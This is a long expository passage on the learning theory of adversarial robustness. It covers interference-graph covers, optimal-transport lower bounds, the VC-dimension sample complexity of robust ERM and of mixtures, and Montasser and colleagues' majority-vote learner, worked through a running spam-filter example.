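*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half of the inputs are negative and lie at 0, a quarter are positive and lie at −1, and a quarter are positive and lie at +1. The adversary can move any input by up to 1. The learner has only two classifiers; one answers "positive" only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of +1/2. Each has a robust risk of 1, and tossing a coin between them lowers the risk to 3/4. But a learner free to use any rule can answer "negative" everywhere and err only on the positives, for a robust risk of 1/2. No rule can do better, because the negative inputs at 0 interfere with all the positives, so the lightest cover of the interference graph has weight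 1/2.

### Computing one prediction at a time

Standard algorithms find the best cover in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. This is too slow for e-mail, where there are far too many possible messages. But the learner only needs a label for the message that arrives, so it can use a local algorithm, which examines a small part of the graph for each query. The answers to all queries must fit a single cover, or the error guarantee fails. *Robust inference and local algorithms* (2015) surveys this approach.

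Feige and colleagues start from an existing local algorithm that reports whether a given edge belongs to a near-maximum matching. For equally likely inputs, their own algorithm then decides as follows whether an input x belongs to the cover:

1. Before any queries, draw an odd number r between 1 and a limit ℓ, and pick one side of the graph, W, at random.
2. If x is unmatched, leave it out.
3. Otherwise, search within r steps of x for paths that start at an unmatched input and alternate between edges outside and inside the matching. If the shortest such path to x has odd length, put x in the cover. If it has even length, leave x out.
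4. If there is no such path, put x in the cover only if it lies on side W.

In the six-input example, the unmatched inputs c and w have no edges, so the other four inputs are decided in step 4. The cover is {a, b} or {u, v}, depending on W. In general, the expected size of the cover is at most 1 + 1/ℓ times the size of the matching. With ℓ = 10, a value of 1/3 gives an error of at most about 0.37, apart from a small chance that the matching routine fails.

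The time for each edge query grows only as the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the constants may be enormous. If each message has up to 100 versions and each version could come from up to 100 messages, a message can have nearly 10,000 neighbours. Searching three steps out could then require examining about a trillion messages. The method suits problems in which each input interferes with only a few others.

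### When there are three or more labels

With more than two labels, knowing which pairs of inputs interfere is no longer enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows this with three equally likely inputs with different labels, where each pair shares a version.

If all three also share one version, the adversary always sends it, and no learner can get an error below 2/3. If the three inputs have no version in common, the learner can toss a coin between the two possible labels whenever it receives a shared version. Each input then gets the right label with probability 1/2, so the error falls to 1/2. A fixed rule can be right on only one of the three inputs, because any two of them share a version, so its error is still 2/3. The threshold argument fails here because a single number h(z) no longer describes the learner's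 choice.

Feige, Mansour and Schapire extended the theory to many labels in *Robust Inference for Multiclass Classification* (2018). They replace the graph with a hypergraph, whose edges may contain more than two inputs. In Dai and colleagues' version, a set of inputs forms a hyperedge if their labels all differ and they have a common version. The learner chooses for each input x a probability q(x) of being right whatever the adversary does, and solves

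maximise Σ D(x)·q(x), subject to q(x) ≥ 0 and Σ q(x) ≤ 1 over each hyperedge

Any q that meets these constraints is achievable. On seeing z, the learner gives each label the largest q(x) among the inputs with that label that can produce z. The inputs that attain these values, one per label, form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The learner's optimal q is a maximum fractional independent set. The adversary's optimal policy comes from the dual problem, a minimum fractional set cover. It assigns non-negative weights to the hyperedges so that, for each input, the weights of the hyperedges containing it add up to at least its probability. In the three-input example without a common version, q is 1/2 for each input, and the adversary sends each input to either of its two shared versions with equal probability.

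The randomised problem is a linear program, so it can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the hypergraph. Dai and colleagues point out that finding the best fixed rule is NP-hard, because it means finding the heaviest set of inputs with no interfering pair. With two labels, both problems can be solved in polynomial time and have the same optimal value.

How much a learner loses by not randomising depends on which inputs overlap, meaning that the adversary can move them to the same point. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs that the adversary can move by up to a fixed distance. In one example, five equally likely inputs with different labels form a ring, and each overlaps only with its two neighbours. A fixed rule can be right on at most two of them, for an error of 3/5, while a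 randomised rule achieves an error of 1/2. In another example, K inputs with K different labels overlap in every pair, but the adversary cannot move any three to the same point. The best fixed rule has an error of 1 − 1/K and the best randomised rule has an error of 1/2, so with ten labels the errors are 90% and 50%.

They also prove when such a gap can arise. For a given set of labelled points, there are probabilities that make randomising worthwhile exactly when at least one of two patterns occurs:

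- a group of inputs interferes in every pair but has no version common to the whole group;
- the graph contains a ring of five or more inputs, odd in number, with edges only between neighbours, or the complement of such a ring.

Neither pattern can occur with two labels. Only the second can occur if the adversary may change every coordinate by up to a fixed amount, which is the usual limit for images. The allowed changes then form boxes, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point.

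In practice the gap may be small. On the ten-label image dataset CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million hyperedges of size three and 10 million of size four at one corruption budget. Adding them to the linear program did not change the computed lower bound. At the small budgets common in practice, their upper bound for fixed rules was also close to their lower bound for randomised ones.

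### The continuous version: optimal transport

Real inputs such as images are better described by a continuous distribution, so there is no finite graph to match. Optimal transport takes its place. This is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, consider two equally likely labels and set the cost of pairing a positive input with a negative one at 0 if they share a version and 1 if they don't. Let C be the least average cost of pairing up the two classes. They prove that

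least robust error = (1 − C) / 2

The formula gives the right answer for the six inputs. The pairs (a, v) and (b, u) each have cost 0, and the pair (c, w) has cost 1. The average cost is 1/3, so the minimum robust error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof of the formula.

For normal distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem exactly. In one dimension, let the two classes have means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ, and let the adversary move each input by up to β, where β is at most μ. The best adversary shifts both classes towards each other, which gives

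least robust error = Q((μ − β)/σ)

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For μ = 2 and σ = 1, the error is 2.3% without an adversary, 15.9% with β = 1, and 50% with β = 2.

With several independent features of equal variance, an adversary that can change each one by up to β can remove all the information from any feature whose mean is within β of zero. The best robust rule ignores these features, which raises its ordinary error because they would still have helped on clean inputs.

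The transport formula covers two labels and unrestricted classifiers. Meunier and colleagues prove a minimax equality that also holds for many labels and for restricted sets of classifiers, provided the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. The adversary always has an optimal randomised strategy. The learner may not, but it can get arbitrarily close to the value of the game, so approximate equilibria always exist.

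### Lower bounds on image datasets

The formula gives a lower bound on the error of every possible classifier on a given collection of images. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images each of the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and did the same with two classes each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They linked two images from different classes if the distance between them was at most 2β, because the adversary could then move both to the midpoint. They then computed the best matching.

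When the adversary could change each pixel by up to β, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound was almost always 0 until β reached 0.5. At 0.5 it jumped to 50%, because a change that large can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Pydi and Jog also report non-zero bounds for some settings on these three datasets and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Dai and colleagues computed bounds for all ten classes and compared them with the best models on a leaderboard of provably robust classifiers. The budget here limits the Euclidean distance between the original and corrupted images.

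| Dataset | Budget | Lower bound on error | Error of the best certified model (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0 | 80% |

A bound of 0 means that no two images with different labels interfere, so some rule classifies every corrupted version of every image correctly. The errors in the last column therefore come from the models and their training. But the perfect rule could memorise the training images and fail on new ones. The bounds can also be too low for the distribution the images came from. On average, the lowest achievable robust error on a random sample is no higher than on the whole distribution, because a rule made for the sample only has to separate the images in it.

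## Infinite classes with k corruptions per input

The finite-class bound grows with log|H|, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class, such as the cut-off filters when the cut-off can be any real number. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, replaced log|H| with the VC dimension d. The game algorithm stays the same because it accesses H only through the ERM oracle, but they needed a new proof that a mixture's performance on the training sample carries over to new inputs. With this proof, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of the finite case's 1/ε⁴, but it now also grows in proportion to k. A different way of counting reduces the dependence on k to a power of log k.

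### A maximum of k averages

Number the corrupted versions of each input, so that ρ(x) becomes a list z₁(x), …, z_k(x). If an input has fewer than k versions, repeat one of them. The expected loss of a mixture Q at position j of the list is

f_j(x, y) = Σ_h Q(h) · 1[h(z_j(x)) ≠ y]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The adversary picks the worst position, so the mixture's robust loss is the maximum of f₁, …, f_k. Take again the message with three versions, each of which fools a different filter. A mixture with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a loss of 1/2 at one position and 1/4 at the other two, and its robust loss is 1/2.

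The loss of a hypothesis at position j depends on how it labels one point per input, so the losses at that position form a class of VC dimension at most d. The Rademacher complexity of such a class is at most C√(d/n), where C is a numerical constant whose value changes from one formula to the next below. Allowing mixtures doesn't raise the complexity, because a mixture's correlation with the random signs is a weighted average of its hypotheses' correlations and so is at most the largest of them.

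The same averaging argument fails when applied directly to the robust losses, because a mixture's robust loss need not equal the average of its members' robust losses. In the three-filter example, every filter has a robust loss of 1, but the uniform mixture has a robust loss of 1/3. The proof therefore has to remove the maximum before averaging.

### Removing the maximum

Contraction inequalities are the standard tool for this. The basic inequality covers functions of one number that never increase distances. Applying such a function to the values of every member of a class does not raise the class's Rademacher complexity. The maximum takes k numbers, so it requires a vector version of the inequality.

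Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, prove one for functions that change by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. The maximum is such a function, since if no f_j moves by more than 0.1, neither does their maximum. (They credit the question that led to the result to Kontorovich, one of the three authors of the robust bound.) For the robust losses of mixtures, their inequality gives

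Rad(robust losses) ≤ C · √k · (largest Rad at any one position) · log^(3/2+α)(n)

for any α > 0, where C now depends on α. The factor √k comes from the way the proof approximates the class:

1. Fix a scale γ. For each position, draw up a finite list of loss sequences such that every mixture's losses at that position are within γ of some sequence on the list, on all n inputs. Such a list is called a cover.
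2. Take one sequence from each of the k lists and compute their maximum, input by input. If each list has M entries, this produces at most M^k sequences. They cover the robust losses at the same scale γ, because a maximum moves no more than its largest entry.
3. Bound the Rademacher complexity by adding up, over finer and finer scales, the square root of the logarithm of the cover's size. The logarithm of M^k is k·log M, and its square root contains √k.
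4. Use two known lemmas to bound log M by the Rademacher complexity at a single position.

The complexity on the right-hand side is the worst over all possible sets of n points, which may be larger than the complexity on the actual sample. Foster and Rakhlin give an example in which using the actual sample would cost a factor of k instead of √k. This makes no difference for a class of finite VC dimension, because C√(d/n) holds for every set of n points. The February 2021 preprint by Attias and colleagues combines the two facts into

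Rad(robust losses) ≤ C · √(k·d/n) · log^(3/2+α)(n)

### Solving for the number of examples

To find out how many examples are enough, set the right-hand side equal to ε and solve for n. Squaring both sides gives

n = C² · (k·d/ε²) · log^(3+2α)(n)

We can replace the n inside the logarithm with k·d/ε² if we use a larger constant. For the spam filter, with k = 100, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, k·d/ε² is 100,000. This figure leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The logarithmic factors are not small, since the cube of ln n is about 1,500 at n = 100,000.

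The stated rate has changed twice since 2019. Leaving out the term for the failure probability δ, the versions are:

| Version | Stated number of examples |
|---|---|
| 2019 conference paper | k·log(k)·d / ε² |
| February 2021 preprint | √(k·d) / ε², times logarithms |
| 2022 journal abstract | k·d·log^(3/2+α)(k·d) / ε² |

Boob and Netrapalli found a mistake in a lemma that the 2019 proof relied on. The preprint credits them and uses Foster and Rakhlin's inequality instead, but its stated rate has a square root that squaring should have removed. When k = 1, each input has only one version, so robust learning is ordinary learning. The stated rate would then make √d/ε² examples sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. For large d, this is fewer than the d/ε² examples that every learner needs in the worst case.

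The abstract of the journal version by Attias and colleagues has k·d without the root, and the exponent of its logarithm is 3/2 + α instead of the 3 + 2α calculated above. At n = 100,000 and with α close to 0, the smaller exponent makes the logarithmic factor about 39 instead of 1,500.

Fortunately, nothing hangs on the exponent, because an older inequality gives the same rate with no logarithms at all. Foster and Rakhlin quote it from a 2016 paper by Andreas Maurer. It replaces the maximum with a sum over all k positions and tosses a separate coin σᵢⱼ for every version of every input:

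Rad(robust losses) ≤ (√2/n) · E[ sup over Q of Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢⱼ f_j(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

For vector-valued functions in general, this can be much weaker than the newer inequality, since the right-hand side can be about k times the complexity at one position. In the special case of mixtures, the double sum is linear in Q, so by the averaging argument a single hypothesis attains the supremum. The supremum is then over a class of VC dimension d on nk points, so its expectation is at most C√(d·nk). Dividing by n gives C√(k·d/n).

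So (k·d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough, up to a constant factor, for every mixture's training risk to be within ε of its true risk. This is fewer than the rate in the journal abstract requires, so that rate is correct regardless of which exponent is right for the proof that uses Foster and Rakhlin's inequality.

### Single hypotheses cost only a factor of log k

A learner that outputs one hypothesis from H needs far fewer examples, and the proof is only a few lines long. Write down every corrupted version of every training input. There are at most nk of them. Once we know how a hypothesis labels these nk points, we know its robust loss on each of the n examples. The number of different patterns of robust loss is therefore no larger than the number of ways H can label nk points, which by Sauer's lemma is at most

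(enk/d)^d

The robust losses shatter n examples only if they produce all 2ⁿ patterns on them. This is impossible once 2ⁿ exceeds (enk/d)^d, which happens when n is a large enough constant times d·log k (for k ≥ 2). The class of robust losses therefore has VC dimension O(d log k), and robust ERM needs about d·log(k)/ε² examples.

For d = 10 and k = 100, the two sides of the inequality cross between n = 116 and n = 117, so the robust losses have VC dimension at most 116. The same calculation for k = 1 gives 30, although the true value is 10, so part of the increase from 10 to 116 comes from slack in Sauer's lemma. Raising k from 100 to 10,000 only raises the bound from 116 to about 190.

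Montasser includes this proof in a 2023 thesis on robust learning and credits the result to the journal paper by Attias and colleagues. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proves the same bound in an appendix, also using Sauer's lemma.

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) pointed out that the k log k bound from the same year also covers robust ERM, because a single hypothesis is a mixture with all its weight on that hypothesis. They also reduced the dependence on k to roughly log k, but only for an improper learner that takes a majority vote. In each round, their learner fits a hypothesis to a number of training examples proportional to d. If some hypothesis in H is right on all nk corrupted versions, about log(nk) rounds are enough for the vote to be right on all of them. The vote then depends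 on about d·log(nk) examples, and a predictor that depends on so few of its training examples can't overfit by much.

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues said they did not know whether robust ERM, or any other proper learner, could succeed with a number of training examples that grows only as a power of log k. The counting argument shows that robust ERM can. Montasser and colleagues also showed that the number a proper learner needs must sometimes grow at least in proportion to log k, whatever the VC dimension, so robust ERM can't improve much on d log k in general. An improper learner can, because the same paper gives a bound for majority votes that does not depend on k. That bound can grow exponentially with d, but in 2026 Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri reduced the growth to linear.

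Mixtures still matter for two reasons. Robust ERM may be hard to compute, and the game algorithm returns a mixture. The best mixture can also have a much lower robust risk than the best single hypothesis.

### Covering all positions at once

The gap between k for mixtures and log k for single hypotheses is suspicious, because mixtures are built from the same hypotheses. Foster and Rakhlin note that the √k in their inequality is optimal up to logarithmic factors for general vector-valued functions. But their proof of the inequality combines the k lists as if a function could behave at one position independently of the others. A mixture has only one set of probabilities, which determines its losses at all k positions, so most of the M^k combinations in step 2 don't correspond to any mixture.

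In *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) give the closest published argument that avoids this waste. They add the corrupted versions of every training input to the sample and cover the class once, on the enlarged sample. If there are infinitely many corruptions, they first replace them with a finite grid, fine enough that the loss changes little between neighbouring grid points. The enlarged sample may be enormous, but for many classes its size enters the final bound only through the square root of its logarithm. They apply this argument to linear classifiers and neural networks. None of these papers does the short calculation needed for mixtures over a class of finite VC dimension.

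**Approximate the mixture.** As in the finite case, replace Q with the average of N hypotheses drawn from it, which misses the mixture's loss at a given corrupted version by more than γ with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nγ²). There are nk versions. If 2nk·exp(−2Nγ²) is less than 1, some draw must be accurate to within γ at all of them, and for that it is enough to take

N > ln(2nk) / (2γ²)

H can label the nk points in at most (enk/d)^d ways, so averages of N hypotheses produce at most (enk/d)^(dN) different loss patterns.

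**Take the maximum.** If an average is within γ of the mixture at every version of an input, its largest loss on that input is within γ of the mixture's largest loss. The short averages therefore cover the robust losses of all mixtures. Writing N(γ) for the size of this cover, and ignoring the rounding of N to a whole number,

ln N(γ) ≤ d · ln(2nk) · ln(enk/d) / (2γ²)

For 1,000 training messages with 100 versions each and γ = 0.1, averaging 611 hypotheses is enough, and the logarithm of the cover's size is about 62,000. Applying the same counting method to each position separately and then multiplying the lists together, as in step 2, gives a logarithm of about 2.1 million, 34 times as large.

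**Add up the scales.** Using this cover at a single scale would bring back the 1/ε⁴ of the finite case. Foster and Rakhlin's step 3 avoids this by using all scales together. In their form of the inequality, for any β between 0 and 1,

Rad ≤ 4β + (12/√n) · ∫ from β to 1 of √(ln N(γ)) dγ

It works because coarse approximations are few in number, and although fine approximations are numerous, each differs only slightly from a coarser one and so adds little to the correlation with random signs. Here √(ln N(γ)) is a constant divided by γ, and the integral of 1/γ from β to 1 is only ln(1/β). Choosing β = 1/√n gives

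Rad ≤ C · √(d/n) · ln(nk) · ln(n)

for n and k of at least 2. Solving for n as before gives d/ε² times ln²(nk)·ln²(n), with n inside the logarithms again replaceable. The number of corruptions now appears only inside a logarithm.

The square on ln(nk) can also be avoided. The lemmas that Foster and Rakhlin use in step 4 also apply to all nk points at once, and they bound ln N(γ) by a constant times (d/γ²)·log^(1+α)(nk) for any α > 0. The dependence on k is then only slightly worse than log k, so the bounds for mixtures and single hypotheses grow with k at almost the same rate.

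### The bounds on the running example

For the spam filter, d·ln(k)/ε² is about 4,600, compared with 100,000 for k·d/ε² and 1,000 for ordinary agnostic learning. These figures leave out constants and the other logarithms, so they are useful mainly for comparing how the bounds grow. Including the constants can change their order.

On average over training samples, a learner that minimises the empirical robust risk has a true risk at most 2·Rad above the best possible, so a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.05 keeps the average excess to at most 0.1. For a finite number P of loss patterns with values between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(ln P/(2n)). Combining this bound with Sauer's lemma gives √(d·ln(enk/d)/(2n)) for single hypotheses. Applying the same combination to all nk points in Maurer's inequality gives √(k·d·ln(enk/d)/n) for mixtures. This bound again contains a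 logarithm but has no unknown constant.

| Predictors | Growth | d = 10, k = 100, ε = 0.1 | With explicit constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hypotheses | d·ln k/ε² | 4,600 | 27,000 |
| Mixtures, by contraction | k·d/ε² | 100,000 | 7.7 million |
| Mixtures, by short averages | d·ln k/ε² | 4,600 | more than 10 billion |

So for mixtures with k = 100, the bound that grows in proportion to k is much better, and with these constants the logarithmic bound is better only when k is above 100,000. Such a k is not unrealistic for a spam filter, since a message has 131,072 versions if the sender can spell each of 17 words in two ways.

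A learner of mixtures probably doesn't need millions of examples here, let alone billions. The constants come from inequalities that hold for every class and every distribution, and the factor of 12 in the sum over scales is especially loose. A designer who can compute robust ERM has a guarantee with far fewer examples, 27,000, but only of coming close to the best single filter. A designer who has only an ordinary ERM routine can still run the game algorithm and then estimate the mixture's robust error on clean messages not used in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 such messages are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, whatever d and k are.

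## Unlimited corruptions: why choosing one hypothesis can fail

When corruption sets are infinite, as they usually are for images, the bound of d·log(k)/ε² examples for robust ERM gives no guarantee. A better proof can't fix this in general, because in 2019 Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even in the realizable case and with any number of examples. Their result covers robust ERM and training methods that minimise a smooth substitute for the robust loss, because both return a member of H. The majority-vote learner from the same paper works for every class of finite VC dimension, though its bound can grow exponentially with d.

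### Hypotheses with private errors

The construction uses m inputs, all labelled positive and far enough apart that no two share a corrupted version. For every subset of these inputs, H contains one hypothesis that fails on exactly that subset. It labels one corrupted version of each input in the subset negative and everything else positive. No other hypothesis in H mislabels any of those versions. The corruption sets in the proof are balls of a fixed radius, so only the hypotheses are unusual.

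With m = 2 there are four hypotheses. Below, a₁ and a₁₂ are versions of x₁, and b₂ and b₁₂ are versions of x₂:

| | x₁ | a₁ | a₁₂ | x₂ | b₂ | b₁₂ | Robust loss on x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0, 0 |
| h₁ | + | − | + | + | + | + | 1, 0 |
| h₂ | + | + | + | + | − | + | 0, 1 |
| h₁₂ | + | + | − | + | + | − | 1, 1 |

The last column contains all four patterns, so the robust losses shatter the two inputs. The hypotheses themselves can't shatter any two points, because that would require one hypothesis that labels both points negative and another that labels only one of them negative. If a hypothesis labels both points negative, they are its private points, so every other hypothesis labels both positive. The same argument works for every m, so d stays at 1 while the VC dimension of the robust losses is at least m. Montasser credits Cullina, Bhagoji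 and Mittal (2018) with the first example of such a gap.

Each input belongs to half of the 2^m subsets, so it needs 2^(m−1) private versions. With k = 100, the construction therefore works for at most seven inputs. The counting argument behind the d·log k bound shows that the robust losses of any class with d = 1 and k = 100 can shatter at most 11 inputs. When k is unlimited, m can be arbitrarily large.

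### Why ten examples are not enough

Suppose the learner has n = 10 examples and there are 30 possible spam messages. H contains only the filters that fail on exactly 10 of these messages, and there are about 30 million such filters. Only 20 of the messages arrive, each with probability 1/20. One filter fails on exactly the 10 messages that never arrive, so its robust risk is zero. The learner knows all of this except which 20 messages arrive.

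The labels don't help, because every message is spam. The sample shows only that the messages in it are among the 20 that can arrive. If it contains 10 different messages, the other 10 that can arrive are among the 20 unseen messages. Every filter the learner can return fails on 10 messages, so the best choice is one that fails only on unseen messages. On average, 5 of the 10 messages it fails on can arrive, which gives an expected robust risk of 5/20, or 1/4. A sample with repeats provides even less information, and the expected risk, averaged over samples, is about 0.27.

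The same calculation works for every n, with 3n messages, filters that fail on n of them, and 2n messages that arrive. Since 1/4 is an average over all the ways of choosing the 2n messages, for every proper learner there is at least one choice that makes its expected robust risk 1/4 or more. Because a risk can't exceed 1, the learner's risk under that choice is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Robust ERM's empirical robust risk is zero on every sample, so it can't be used to detect this failure.

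A learner with 1,000 examples would almost certainly see all 20 messages, so larger samples need larger sets. Montasser and colleagues combine one such set for every sample size into a single problem. The filters built for one set mislabel every clean message in every other set. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, and no number of examples is enough to learn it properly.

This construction also needs very large corruption sets. Defeating a proper learner with 10 examples takes about 10 million private versions of each message. With k = 100, the construction defeats only learners with up to three examples. Defeating a learner with 1,000 examples takes about 10⁸²⁷ versions per input. Corruption sets for images can be this large. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so an adversary that can only raise each value by one step or leave it alone has about 10⁹²⁵ versions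 to choose from.

### When a single hypothesis is enough

An improper learner can solve the 30-message problem easily. At most one filter errs on any given version, so the majority vote of any three filters labels every version of every message correctly. The vote flags everything, which no filter in H does.

Proper learning works if H always contains a hypothesis close enough to such a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri express this condition with the projection number p, the smallest integer, at least 2, such that for every finite list of hypotheses in H, some member of H matches the list's majority vote on every input where fewer than a fraction 1/p of the list differs from the majority. If p is finite, a proper robust learner needs about (p·d·log p + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case. In the 30-message problem, at most one of the 30 million filters differs from the majority on any given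 input, yet no filter matches the vote on every input, so p is at least 30 million, and for the combined class p is infinite.

The theorem relies on an artificial class of filters, each with secret weak points that no other filter shares, so it doesn't show that adversarial training of neural networks must fail. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether any particular neural-network architecture has such a gap between proper and improper learning.

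### The dual VC dimension

A vote that works for every class needs enough members to be right on infinitely many versions at once, and that number depends on the dual VC dimension d*. This is the size of the largest set of hypotheses that inputs can shatter. Inputs shatter a set of hypotheses if, for every subset, the hypotheses in that subset and no others in the set label some input positive.

For intervals on a line, where each hypothesis labels the points inside its interval positive, d* = 2. If two intervals partly overlap, some points lie in both, some only in the first, some only in the second, and some in neither, which covers all four subsets of the two hypotheses. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, too few for the eight subsets of three hypotheses.

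Patrice Assouad proved in 1983 that d* is always at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Suppose that inputs could shatter 2^(d+1) hypotheses. Give each hypothesis a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position in the string, some input is labelled positive by exactly the hypotheses with a 1 in that position. The hypotheses label these d + 1 inputs in every possible way, which contradicts the VC dimension being d.

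For d = 10 the limit on d* is 2,047. Some classes reach it, but many familiar ones are far below it. Montasser notes that d* equals d for linear classifiers and is at most polynomial in d for some neural networks.

### A vote that is right on every version

The 2019 learner builds its vote in four steps. In the realizable case, they are:

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of s training examples, where s is a constant times d, and make a list of the resulting hypotheses.
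2. Collect every corrupted version of every training input. Group together versions that have the same label and on which every hypothesis on the list gives the same answer, and keep one version from each group.
3. Run a boosting algorithm on the versions that remain. In each round, choose a hypothesis from the list whose errors carry less than a third of the total weight, then shift weight towards the versions it got wrong.
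4. Pick about d* of the chosen hypotheses whose majority vote is right on every remaining version, and return that vote.

Step 2 reduces infinitely many corruptions to finitely many by grouping versions that get the same responses from every hypothesis in the list. A list of L hypotheses can respond to a version in at most 2^L ways, and Sauer's lemma, applied with points and hypotheses swapped, lowers this bound to about (eL/d*)^d*. Keeping one version per group is enough because every voter comes from the list, so if the vote is right on one version, it is right on the whole group.

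Step 3 requires the list to contain a suitable hypothesis whatever the current weights are. If we draw s versions at random according to the weights, ordinary PAC theory guarantees that for at least one possible draw, every hypothesis in H that gets all s versions right errs on less than a third of the total weight. Each version in that draw comes from some training example. Robust ERM on these examples gets all their versions right, including the s in the draw, so its output, which is on the list, is a suitable hypothesis.

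Boosting then needs a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of groups. After these rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen hypotheses are correct on each remaining version. Their majority vote already has zero empirical robust risk, but the number of voters grows with d·d*, and a vote among fewer hypotheses gives a better guarantee.

Step 4 selects a smaller set of voters at random, as with the short averages for mixtures, whose length had to grow with log k. Montasser and colleagues use uniform convergence for the dual class, in which the hypotheses are the sample and each input is a function to estimate. A number of voters proportional to d* is enough to keep the share of correct votes within 1/18 of its original value at every input simultaneously. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the smaller vote is still right on every version. Some selection must achieve this, so the learner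 can search for one rather than depend on a random draw.

### From a small vote to a bound

Each voter depends on about d training examples and there are about d* voters, so about d·d* examples determine the whole vote. This makes the learner a sample-compression scheme, a method whose output someone could reconstruct from a small part of the training set. If a predictor depends on only s′ of the n examples and has zero empirical robust risk, then with probability at least 1 − δ

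R(predictor) ≤ (s′ · ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s′)

The proof is the same as for ordinary learning. For a fixed choice of the s′ examples that determine the predictor, the other n − s′ examples have no influence on it, so they work as a test set. A predictor with robust risk above ε makes no robust errors on this test set with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−s′). There are at most n^s′ ways to pick the s′ examples, and a union bound over them gives the result. As with a single fixed hypothesis, the bound doesn't depend on the size of the corruption sets. For instance, a vote that depends on 50 of 10,000 examples and makes no robust errors on any of the 10,000 has a robust risk of at most 4.7%, with 95% confidence.

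Setting s′ to d·d* and solving for n gives about d·d*/ε examples in the realizable case, up to a logarithmic factor. For the agnostic case, Montasser and colleagues first find the largest part of the training set on which some hypothesis has zero robust error. They then boost again, with the realizable learner as the weak learner, until the vote makes no robust errors on that part. The vote therefore makes no more robust errors on the full training set than the best hypothesis in H. Since the vote can still make some errors, they use a compression bound that allows for them, and the sample size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

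For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, without constants, logarithms and the δ term, the requirements are:

| Case | Growth | d* = 10 | d* = 2,047 | Ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | d·d*/ε | 1,000 | 204,700 | 100 |
| Agnostic | d·d*/ε² | 10,000 | 2,047,000 | 1,000 |

In the agnostic bound with d* = 2,047, the omitted logarithms multiply the figure of about 2 million by roughly 1,500. Still, the bound is finite for any corruption sets, and it is small for the class on which every proper learner fails, because that class has d = 1 and so d* is at most 3.

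The computation is infeasible for all but the smallest problems. Step 1 runs robust ERM on every subset of s examples, where s is a multiple of d. With 1,000 examples, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such subsets even if s is only 10. The boosting step must also store a weight for every group of versions, and the number of groups can grow like n^(d·d*). Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that their learner might not be practical. They suggested that ensemble methods such as bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their votes, deserved more attention.

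### When knowledge of the corruption sets replaces data

A finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, but it isn't necessary. Suppose H contains every possible rule, so that d is infinite, and the adversary can turn any input into any other. Then no rule can do better than giving the same answer to every input, and in the realizable case the learner can tell which answer is right from one example. In a less extreme case, the inputs have infinitely many features, H contains all linear classifiers through the origin, and the adversary can change every feature except the first 10. The learner can then learn a linear classifier on those 10 features and ignore the rest.

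The 2019 paper left a potentially infinite gap between the upper and lower bounds for such problems. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) closed the gap to within logarithmic factors. They first showed that the 2019 learner can fail on problems that another learner solves without any data. The 2019 learner and adversarial training are both what they call local learners, which use the corruption sets of the training inputs but not those of any other inputs.

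Their example has many pairs of inputs, each with one positive input, one negative input and a midpoint between them. The adversary can move exactly one input in each pair to the midpoint. Every hypothesis labels the clean inputs correctly, and the class contains every possible labelling of the midpoints. A learner that knows all the corruption sets can give each midpoint the label of the input that can reach it. A local learner knows which input that is only for the pairs in its sample, and must guess for the rest. If there are three times as many pairs as training examples, at least two-thirds of the pairs are unseen. On average, the learner guesses wrong on half of these midpoints, and each wrong guess lets the adversary cause an error on one of the pair's two inputs. The learner's expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

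The midpoints make d infinite, so the example doesn't contradict the 2019 guarantee. It shows that a learner close to optimal for every problem must use the corruption sets at test time. One defence that does this in practice is randomised smoothing, which classifies a test input by a vote over many noisy copies of it.

### The global one-inclusion graph

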